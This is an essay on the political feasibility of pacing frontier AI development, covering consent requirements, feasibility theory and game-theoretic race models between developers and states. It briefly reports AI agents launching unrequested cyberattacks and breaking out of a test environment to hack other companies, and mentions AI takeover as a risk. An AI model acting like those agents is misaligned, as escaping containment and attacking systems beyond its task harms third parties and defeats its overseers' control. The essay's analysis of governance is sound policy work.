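# Coordination and Political Feasibility as Limits on AI Governance

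## What political feasibility means and what AI safety measures demand

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers (companies or state bodies) that build them. Most proposals for making frontier AI safer need agreement from people other than their proposers. A proposal's political feasibility is how likely decision-makers are to adopt it and keep to it if the actors who favour it try to make that happen.

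One proposed safety measure is a limit on how fast frontier AI may advance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, listed speed limits among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. Larsen and Dean (2026), researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, make a more concrete proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), an independent auditor would check the figures, and developers would shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In Larsen and Dean's example, such research starts at 64% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that capping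 it at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use the year to build something more durable.

Even this modest limit would need a good many people to say yes:

- the frontier developers, who would have to open their books to an auditor and give up research they want to do
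- in the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, if the limit is to bind companies that would rather not join
- the Chinese government, if it is to cover Chinese developers
- other governments whose territory could host the data centres of a developer looking for a way round it

### The kinds of measure

Safety measures aim to lower technical risk, the chance that an AI system causes severe harm, given how its developer builds, tests and secures it. Testing rules require someone to check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission to train or release a model. Security rules require a developer to protect a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, from theft. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, while a pause is a temporary halt to the training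 or deployment of more capable models. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists pauses and licensing regimes alongside safety practices inside companies, new domestic agencies, and agreements between two or more states.

Pacing AI development can be hard to distinguish from pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as letting training continue but making companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as moderating when AIs above a certain capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Under the second definition, a long delay at one capability level would look very much like a pause to a company just below that level. People who endorse "pacing" may therefore be endorsing different things.

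### Constraints, hard and soft

In *On the notion of political feasibility*, the policy analyst Giandomenico Majone (1975) defines a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints. This is stricter than common usage, in which "politically infeasible" often means little more than "I doubt it will happen". Majone argues that anyone who calls a policy politically infeasible should be ready to name the political constraints that block it. He puts these in three groups: limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and the institutional framework.

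All three constraints apply to the speed limit. Its supporters in a legislature have limited time and influence. A cap could fail on distribution if it erased the leading company's lead or locked the others in behind it. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rival firms, is part of the institutional framework. Majone also warned against confusing feasibility with political cost, since a senator can still cast a vote that may lose her her seat.

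Majone's account sorts proposals into feasible and infeasible. The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith made room for degrees. In 2012 Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, described feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and a historical context, and proposed two tests for it. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes them in full. The binary test says that an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if no hard constraint stands in the way. The scalar test compares probabilities. Outcome *O*₁ is more feasible for agent *X* than outcome *O*₂ is for agent *Y* when, given the soft constraints on each,

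P(*O*₁ | *X* tries) > P(*O*₂ | *Y* tries).

Nobody can breach hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature. Soft constraints make an outcome less likely and can change over time. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) illustrates both with a strike. The strikers cannot win every worker in the country a salary above the national average, because that is arithmetically impossible. They might win a 20% raise, though a 10% raise is more likely. In AI policy, a treaty that required each of two rival states to stay ahead of the other would break a hard constraint. A hostile committee chair, a suspicious rival and an awkward competition statute are soft constraints.

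Gilabert advises against choosing a cut-off probability, say 10%, and calling everything below it infeasible. A cut-off would hide differences that matter when choosing between options, such as one long shot being five times as likely as another. This advice suits AI safety, where several of the measures under discussion are long shots.

David Wiens objects to the phrase "if they try". He argues in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that a definition which assumes the agents try will miss whatever prevents them from trying. An AI company, for example, might well succeed in slowing its own research if it tried, but competition keeps it from trying. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Gilabert's later version of the definition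 partly answers Wiens's objection by splitting an outcome into three stages, in which an agent has to be able to decide to act, then carry the action through, and then get the intended result. With AI pacing, much of the difficulty is in the first stage, deciding to act.

Feasibility also depends on who is supposed to act, and when. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union can pick them, but a crowd of unconnected and mostly unwilling people cannot, because it has no procedure for deciding and acting together. Lawford-Smith does not count such a crowd as an agent. The question "Can the AI industry slow down?" has the same problem, because the industry has no common decision procedure and someone would first have to build one.

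Building a governance tool now can change what is feasible later. Lawford-Smith gives the example of learning a language: she cannot speak Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class today and eventually speak it. Similarly, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, which is easier to agree to than a slowdown.

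Obstacles also differ from one agent to the next. Silva (2019) points out in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that a campaign group needs years and a lot of money to change American health policy, while a senator who wants a bill to pass only has to vote for it. In this account, other people's motives count as soft constraints but an agent's own do not, so a senator's reluctance to vote for the bill is an obstacle for the campaigners but doesn't excuse the senator.

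### Four questions that people run together

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006) complained of a similar confusion in *Compass Points*, writing about alternatives to capitalism. He separated desirability, viability and achievability, and noted that some desirable arrangements would not work and some that would work are politically out of reach. He called an arrangement viable if it would keep producing the intended results once in place. For AI measures, it helps to split viability in two, which gives four questions: is the measure desirable, is it technically possible, could its supporters get it adopted, and would the parties keep to it afterwards?

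A measure can be desirable without being technically feasible or likely to become law. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, by the blogger josefely (2026), cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The poll shows that many Americans want slower development, but it does not establish that an auditor could measure a company's research compute accurately, or that a bill to require it would pass.

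Amodei's November essay mixes the question of whether a pause is feasible with whether it is desirable. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first comes close to a constraint in Majone's sense, and only if those states would refuse to join a pause. He may be right that they would refuse, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

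An American case from outside AI shows how hard it can be to keep to a measure. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984) follows a federal programme meant to create jobs in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, paid for an airport hangar and terminal, and the firm that leased the terminal was to hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective, recounts that money was available, local actors seemed supportive and there was little open conflict, yet almost nothing had happened in Oakland after several years. One of the mundane causes was that "agreements had to be maintained after they were reached." An agreement on a speed limit for AI would need more maintenance than those in Oakland, because every new model would give somebody a new reason to leave.

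Wright adds that beliefs about what is politically feasible partly determine what is feasible, which complicates any attempt to estimate feasibility from outside. If every government treats a US–China agreement on AI as hopeless, none will prepare for one.

### Five levels of agreement

One way to compare measures is to ask whose agreement each of them needs.

| Whose agreement | Example | Who stays outside |
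|---|---|---|
| One company | A developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee | Every other developer |
| Several companies | Common safety standards, with a shared limit on the rate of progress | Developers that decline to join |
| One legislature | Mandatory testing, licensing, or a legal cap on research compute | Developers abroad |
| Two rival states | A US–China limit, with checks on compliance | Developers in third countries |
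| Most states | A treaty body that enforces restrictions | The few states that refuse |

Amodei's September plan follows this progression. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators on its own, and by November had begun working with them. The next step, coordination among companies in democracies, faces legal difficulties that he says will take government support to resolve, so it needs governments as well as companies. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

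The same measure can appear at several levels. One company could cap its own research compute tomorrow, and a treaty could impose the same cap on everyone. Levels further down the table cover more of the developers who matter but also involve more people who can refuse. For the bottom level, the review *International AI Institutions* counted forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies. It cautions that such proposals often underestimate how much global governance has changed since states founded the organisations the proposals take as models. States now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions, and the United States has moved from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

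Nor does each level stand for a single consent. "One legislature" in the American case already means two chambers and a president.

### Why the number of consents matters

Suppose a US–China speed limit needed just five consents: the House, the Senate, the president, the Chinese government and the government of one other country with large data centres. Give each an 80% chance of agreeing, which is generous, and suppose that each decides independently of the rest. The chance that all five agree is

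0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If a measure needs the consent of five parties, and each is independently 80% likely to agree, it fails about two times in three even though every party would probably accept it. Raising each party's chance of agreeing to 90% gives the measure a 59% chance of passing. For even odds, each party must be about 87% likely to agree. If ten parties must agree, each with an 80% chance, the measure's chance of passing falls to 11%.

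Pressman and Wildavsky used this kind of multiplication to explain why it is surprising that federal programmes work at all. Many do work, which counts against the model. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, its probabilities had no empirical support, and it fits only one special case of how programmes proceed. The 80% above is likewise only an illustration.

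One questionable assumption is that each party gets only one chance to say yes. If supporters can go back once to anyone who refuses, and the second attempt also has an 80% chance of success, the chance that each party consents rises to 96%, and the chance that all five do rises to 82%. But second attempts take time, and there may not be enough of it when a measure is aimed at a fast-moving technology.

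Independence is the weaker assumption. The correct formula multiplies the chance that the first party agrees by the chance that the second agrees given that the first has, and so on. If the first party has an 80% chance of agreeing, and the chance for each of the other four rises to 95% once the earlier parties have agreed, the chance that all five agree is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%. When five parties are each 80% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if they all agree in the same circumstances, and zero if their refusals never overlap, so that one party always refuses.

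There are good reasons to expect the chances of some parties consenting to rise together. A single event can move several parties at once. Amodei says that one incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, helped convince him that the whole field must slow down. One party's move can also draw others along. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, although a favourable response commits them to much less than a cap would. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with American regulation and then trying to expand it into an international agreement, so that the first consent improves the odds of the later ones.

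But getting one party's consent can make another's harder to get. A clause that wins over the Senate may lead the Chinese government to reject the agreement. And the more developers agree to hold back, the more the last one stands to gain by refusing.

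## Why rivals race even when all would prefer restraint

A developer that refuses to slow down gains most when all its rivals have slowed down. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that pacing AI as models get more capable "is in everyone's interest". The article called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing.

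Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, give the standard version in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. Betrayal here is a form of defection. In AI, defection means breaking an agreement, or declining to hold back, while others show restraint.

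The stag hunt is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, though the two are easily confused. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best to go for the stag if they expect help and for the rabbit otherwise. In a coordination problem like this one, each actor's best choice depends on what the others do, so all may end up worse off than they need to be.

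What an agreement between AI developers has to do depends on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would break its promise even if it were sure its rivals would keep theirs, so the agreement has to be backed by penalties or rewards. In a stag hunt, a developer would keep its promise if it were sure the others would too, so it only needs that assurance.

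### One example, two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or show restraint. The prize for building powerful AI is worth 10. They split it evenly if both make the same choice, and a lone racer wins all of it. Racing can cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a loss of 20, even if only one of them raced. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one developer races, *p* if both do, and zero if neither does.

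| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | *q* = 0.10, *p* = 0.20 | *q* = 0.25, *p* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Restrain | 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* | 7 | 2.5 |
| Restrain | Race | −20*q* | −2 | −5 |
| Race | Race | 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* | 0 | −3.75 |

With *q* at 0.10 and *p* at 0.20, racing yields 7 and restraint yields 5 if the rival restrains. If the rival races, racing yields 0 and restraint yields −2. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 0, although each would get 5 if both restrained.

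With *q* at 0.25 and *p* at 0.35, racing against a restrained rival yields only 2.5, while mutual restraint yields 5, so a developer that trusts its rival to show restraint prefers to do the same. If the rival races, the developer still prefers to race, since −3.75 is better than −5. The game is now a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

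Which of the two occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability *r*, restraint has an expected payoff of 5*r* − 5(1 − *r*) and racing has an expected payoff of 2.5*r* − 3.75(1 − *r*). These are equal at *r* = 1/3, so even modest trust is enough: each developer restrains if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will. If both think the chance is lower, both race and get −3.75 each, and racing is the right choice given what they expect.

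The game changes from one to the other at *q* = 1/6, where 10 − 30*q* = 5. This threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If each developer loses *C* instead of 20, the threshold is *q* = 5/(10 + *C*), so a loss of 90 lowers it to 5%. Developers who disagree about *q* may therefore be playing different games without knowing it.

The extra danger from a second racer also affects the choice. With *q* at 0.10 and *p* at 0.30, a developer whose rival races gets −2.5 from racing too and −2 from holding back. Each developer then wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

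### The same switch in published models

The RAND model has the same structure but different inputs. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Countries on the same path have equal chances of being first, while a country that stays on the baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with a probability *x* below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses it *c*. Abraham and colleagues get a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds the loss and a coordination game like the stag hunt when it doesn't. With *A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 3, so a shared loss of 2 gives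 the dilemma and a shared loss of 4 gives the coordination game.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar threshold for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It answers Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A lone builder gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI and suffers *D* if it doesn't, so building alone has a negative expected value once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). Ash's 50% is right only if the loss from doom is no larger than the gain from winning. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times the gain, the threshold is 1%.

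The post's author adds that this makes an agreement feasible only in the game-theoretic sense, leaving aside politics and personalities. One reader objected in the comments that *W* could be very large for an individual in charge, who might avoid dying of old age only if progress is fast. That would push the threshold back up, and it shows that *W* and *D* depend on who makes the decision.

Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even the largest catastrophe does not deter racing. In the two-developer example, suppose the rival is certain to race and joining it adds no danger, so that *p* = *q*. Restraint then has an expected payoff of −20*q*, and racing has one of 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*. The −20*q* cancels, so racing is ahead by 5(1 − *q*) whether the harm from the catastrophe is 20 or 20 million. Tan calls this the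 cancellation effect. He calls the conditions under which rational players deploy AI despite a negative expected result the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the players' decisions stay the same while the harm from them increases. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, since the winner would still take everything.

The cancellation depends on both assumptions. If a second racer raises the danger from 25% to 35%, the cost of catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a developer in the example would choose restraint even against a racing rival if that cost exceeded 32.5. Tan defends the assumption that the rival is certain to race by distinguishing his model from the RAND one. Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing whether to start a race, while he describes players already in one, which is a fair description of 2026. But the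 fact that rivals are racing now doesn't settle what they would do if offered a credible way to stop together.

### When safety is a matter of degree

Besides choosing between racing and restraint, developers decide how long to test a model and how many warning signs to investigate before releasing it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early race model that later authors still build on, each team chooses its own level of safety.

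Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

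Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and if this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses total safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

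| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams or more enmity between them. But when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

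More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions, but with full knowledge they run a 42% risk of disaster. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. This limit falls as the lead shrinks, so the risk in this model is highest when the race is close and everyone knows it. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster to stay in front.

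The worst figures come from setting *e* to 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A developer that would much prefer a competitor's safe AI to a catastrophe has a lower *e* and takes fewer risks.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the result that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. It models states racing to use a powerful and dangerous military technology, and finds that news about a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.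 Proposals to make developers disclose their progress would be hard to defend if knowledge of rivals always increased the danger.

That exception partly explains the older result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so the race is as decisive as possible. Real AI competition seems less decisive so far, since several companies sell frontier models at once. It would become more decisive if the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement could leave everyone else behind.

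Knowing too little about a rival can also be dangerous. The same article describes earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, and so takes more risk than it would with accurate information. A developer that hears only rumours about a competitor's unreleased model could easily make this mistake.

Danger also depends on how capable the laggard is and how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly adversarial, the laggard may use it while still behind.

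### Leaders, laggards and time

Suppose one developer in the two-developer example is ahead rather than equal, and would get 8 of the 10 if both restrained, leaving 2 for the other. The leader is tempted to break mutual restraint only when *q* is below 1/15 (about 7%), while the laggard is tempted whenever *q* is below 4/15 (about 27%). Between those values, the leader would want to keep an agreement and the laggard would not.

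Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work through such asymmetries for two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races at a 15% risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They let the catastrophe be worse than losing the race, and find four possible situations:

- *safe harmony*, in which the feared loss is so large that both states pause
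- *preemption*, in which both race
- *trust*, in which both would rather pause together but each fears being the only one to do so
- *subversion*, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it

Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A joint pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. According to the paper, the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which favours a moratorium. But Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) are closing the gap with American ones, and in this model a smaller gap makes a moratorium less likely.

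In both this model and the two-developer example, each side chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm develops at a speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

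Their result depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate of disaster that stands in for the changing risk along the path of a race:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms race, and no lasting joint slowdown is stable
- between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle zone lies between 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader whose rival always races will race too, because it gets 0.3448 (per unit of its starting profit) by racing at once and only 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

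Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises to 0.9 and the hazard above the safety line is constant, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with safety give up much less growth. But restraint that would have been stable early on may not be available later. If capability has already run far ahead of safety, the leader in this model races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime.

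This is close to the opposite of Tan's conclusion because the models differ on what a pause can achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's own capability determines the danger, so a pause by the leader makes the world safer for a while even if the rival keeps racing. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, and the pause only determines who wins. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time, because violations are harder to detect. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing how close a rival is can provoke a sprint. The two findings are compatible because Fudenberg and Koh's concerns a different kind of information, whether a rival has kept its word, which can prevent a sprint.

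### Is AI development a race at all?

Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development has the structure of an overgrazed common pasture. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. Several independent actors make their own choices.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and the choice affects the others.
3. Seeking the advantage pays more whatever the others do.
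4. Everyone would be better off if all restrained than if none did.
5. Something in the situation makes agreements hard to enforce.

If the third and fourth conditions both hold, universal defection is the only equilibrium in a game played once. The two-developer example meets both conditions when *q* is 0.10 but fails the third when *q* is 0.25.

Dasdan's case for the third condition in AI has two parts. If competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead, and if they accelerate, it must follow or become obsolete. The first part leaves out the risk of catastrophe, so in the example it counts the prize of 10 but not the 30*q*. Yet he relies on that risk for the fourth condition, where it makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint. A danger large enough to make everyone regret the race may also be large enough to stop a developer from starting one alone. Dasdan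 partly concedes this in his November 2026 revision, where he writes that dominance in AI is "argued, not derived", that each comparison has to count the risks of both outcomes, and that the problem may be one of assurance, as in a stag hunt.

He also scores AI governance at 3,981 on a "Tragedy Index", against 1,000 for climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry. The index averages his own ratings of the five conditions on a scale of powers of ten, except that he replaces the third condition with how strongly an actor wants to defect when others are defecting. That incentive also exists in a stag hunt, so a high score doesn't distinguish the two games.

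Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has disputed the arms-race comparison for several years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) considers the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, and contrasts building a safer machine first with trying to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Grace modelled the choice as a game. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, she found that the best strategy is very sensitive to the numbers used, and that many reasonable choices favour not racing. A summary of her 2023 essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* says her main reason for disputing the comparison is that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the AI itself may win this one.

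Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the companies may not be in an arms race, even though they are plainly racing and say so. By "arms race" she means a situation in which going fast is good for the one who does it. Chess champions might play one another as hard as they can without there being a tournament to win, and the companies may likewise be going fast because they have misjudged what is in their interest.

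Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They find reasons to avoid a race in the same assumptions held by people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If the advantage is decisive, a race also makes war between great powers more likely, and states that care about survival should worry about that and about losing control of the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also gives two reasons to put a lower value on racing alone. Fast, less cautious development adds to the danger, and a rival may wipe out much of the lead by theft.

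The opposing view is that the advantage is what makes agreements collapse. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that governments serious enough about AI to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. In his view, "breakout", a sudden dash by one side, would then be too tempting for any arms-control deal to last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how the same fear could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. In the two-developer example, a 10% risk is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, so these officials need not be confused, because they might not regard the catastrophe as many times worse than losing.

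Some actors may not prefer mutual restraint. Suppose that when both developers race, the benefits of AI arrive sooner and the total prize rises from 10 to 14. Mutual racing would then be worth 7 − 27*p* to each developer, which is more than the 5 from mutual restraint as long as *p* is below about 7%. Game theorists call this deadlock, and trust or enforcement would not help, because there is no joint gain to protect. People who put the danger at 1% or 2% and the benefits very high could consistently hold this view. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame notes that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy in January to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". An official who wants dominance for its own sake would not consider parity with China a good outcome.

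Public statements don't reveal which game the companies are in, because a developer would say it wants everyone to slow down in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Its behavior would differ between the two only once it was confident that its rivals were holding back, which has not yet happened. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its own training in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into other companies. The pause shows that a developer can stop alone for a while, but it is weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma because a developer gives up much less in a short halt after a security breach than in a lasting slowdown.

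The prisoner's dilemma seems to me too confident a label for the whole field.

The prisoner's dilemma fits actors who think that catastrophe is unlikely, or not much worse than defeat. The stag hunt better fits those who believe the warnings of the companies' own leaders. Root (2026) similarly found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation.

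### Changing the payoffs

Changing the payoffs can end even a true prisoner's dilemma. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield called for AI companies to cooperate on safe development, and the two-developer example shows several ways to make such cooperation easier.

One way to remove the dilemma is to share the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma with *q* at 0.10 and *p* at 0.20, suppose a lone racer must give a fraction *S* of its winnings to the developer that held back. Racing alone then yields 9(1 − *S*) − 2, and restraint against a racer yields 9*S* − 2. Once *S* exceeds 2/9 (about 22%), restraint is better whatever the rival does. Tan proposes this kind of sharing through clauses that commit a winner to give away part of a windfall.

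Tan's other remedy is liability. Suppose that only developers who raced had to bear the cost of 20. With *q* at 0.25 and *p* at 0.35, a developer that restrains against a racer would get 0 instead of −5, and would have no reason to race too. Damages would be hard to collect after a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could enforce liability after an existential one, but argues that it would still deter developers because they cannot tell before deploying whether a failure would be survivable.

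A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, since each side loses something by leaving. When the rewards for being ahead are high, though, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is of certain sizes.

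## Disagreement about the danger and about who should decide

Penalties and side payments work on actors who agree about what is at stake. They are less effective on opponents who think the danger is imaginary or who distrust the agency that would collect the penalty. Stakeholders, the groups whose consent, effort or opposition affects whether a measure goes ahead, can object to an AI safety measure for four reasons. They may believe the risk is small. They may care less than others about the harm, or more about what the measure would sacrifice. The measure may burden them more than others, or they may distrust whoever would hold the authority.

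A small calculation keeps the four apart. Suppose a stakeholder supports a measure when

*h* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *d* is how far the stakeholder thinks the measure would lower the chance of catastrophe if somebody ran it honestly, and *h* is the chance that the authority would do so. *L* is how bad the stakeholder considers the catastrophe, and *c* is the stakeholder's own share of the cost. A supporter with *h* = 0.8, *d* = 0.02, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10 values the protection at 16 and accepts the cost of 10. Changing one number at a time gives four opponents:

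| Source of the objection | Number that differs | Value of protection | Cost | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | *d* = 0.01 | 8 | 10 | Evidence that *d* is above 0.0125 |
| Values | *L* = 500 | 8 | 10 | A concession worth more than 2 |
| Shares | *c* = 20 | 16 | 20 | Compensation of more than 4 |
| Distrust | *h* = 0.4 | 8 | 10 | Safeguards that raise *h* above 0.5 |

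More research on the danger would not win over the third opponent, who already agrees with the supporter about it. The second opponent may never see the catastrophe as the supporter does, but a bargain can still win their support. Distrust is partly a factual matter, because people can judge an agency by its record. A new agency has no record, so its founders have to offer limits on its power instead.

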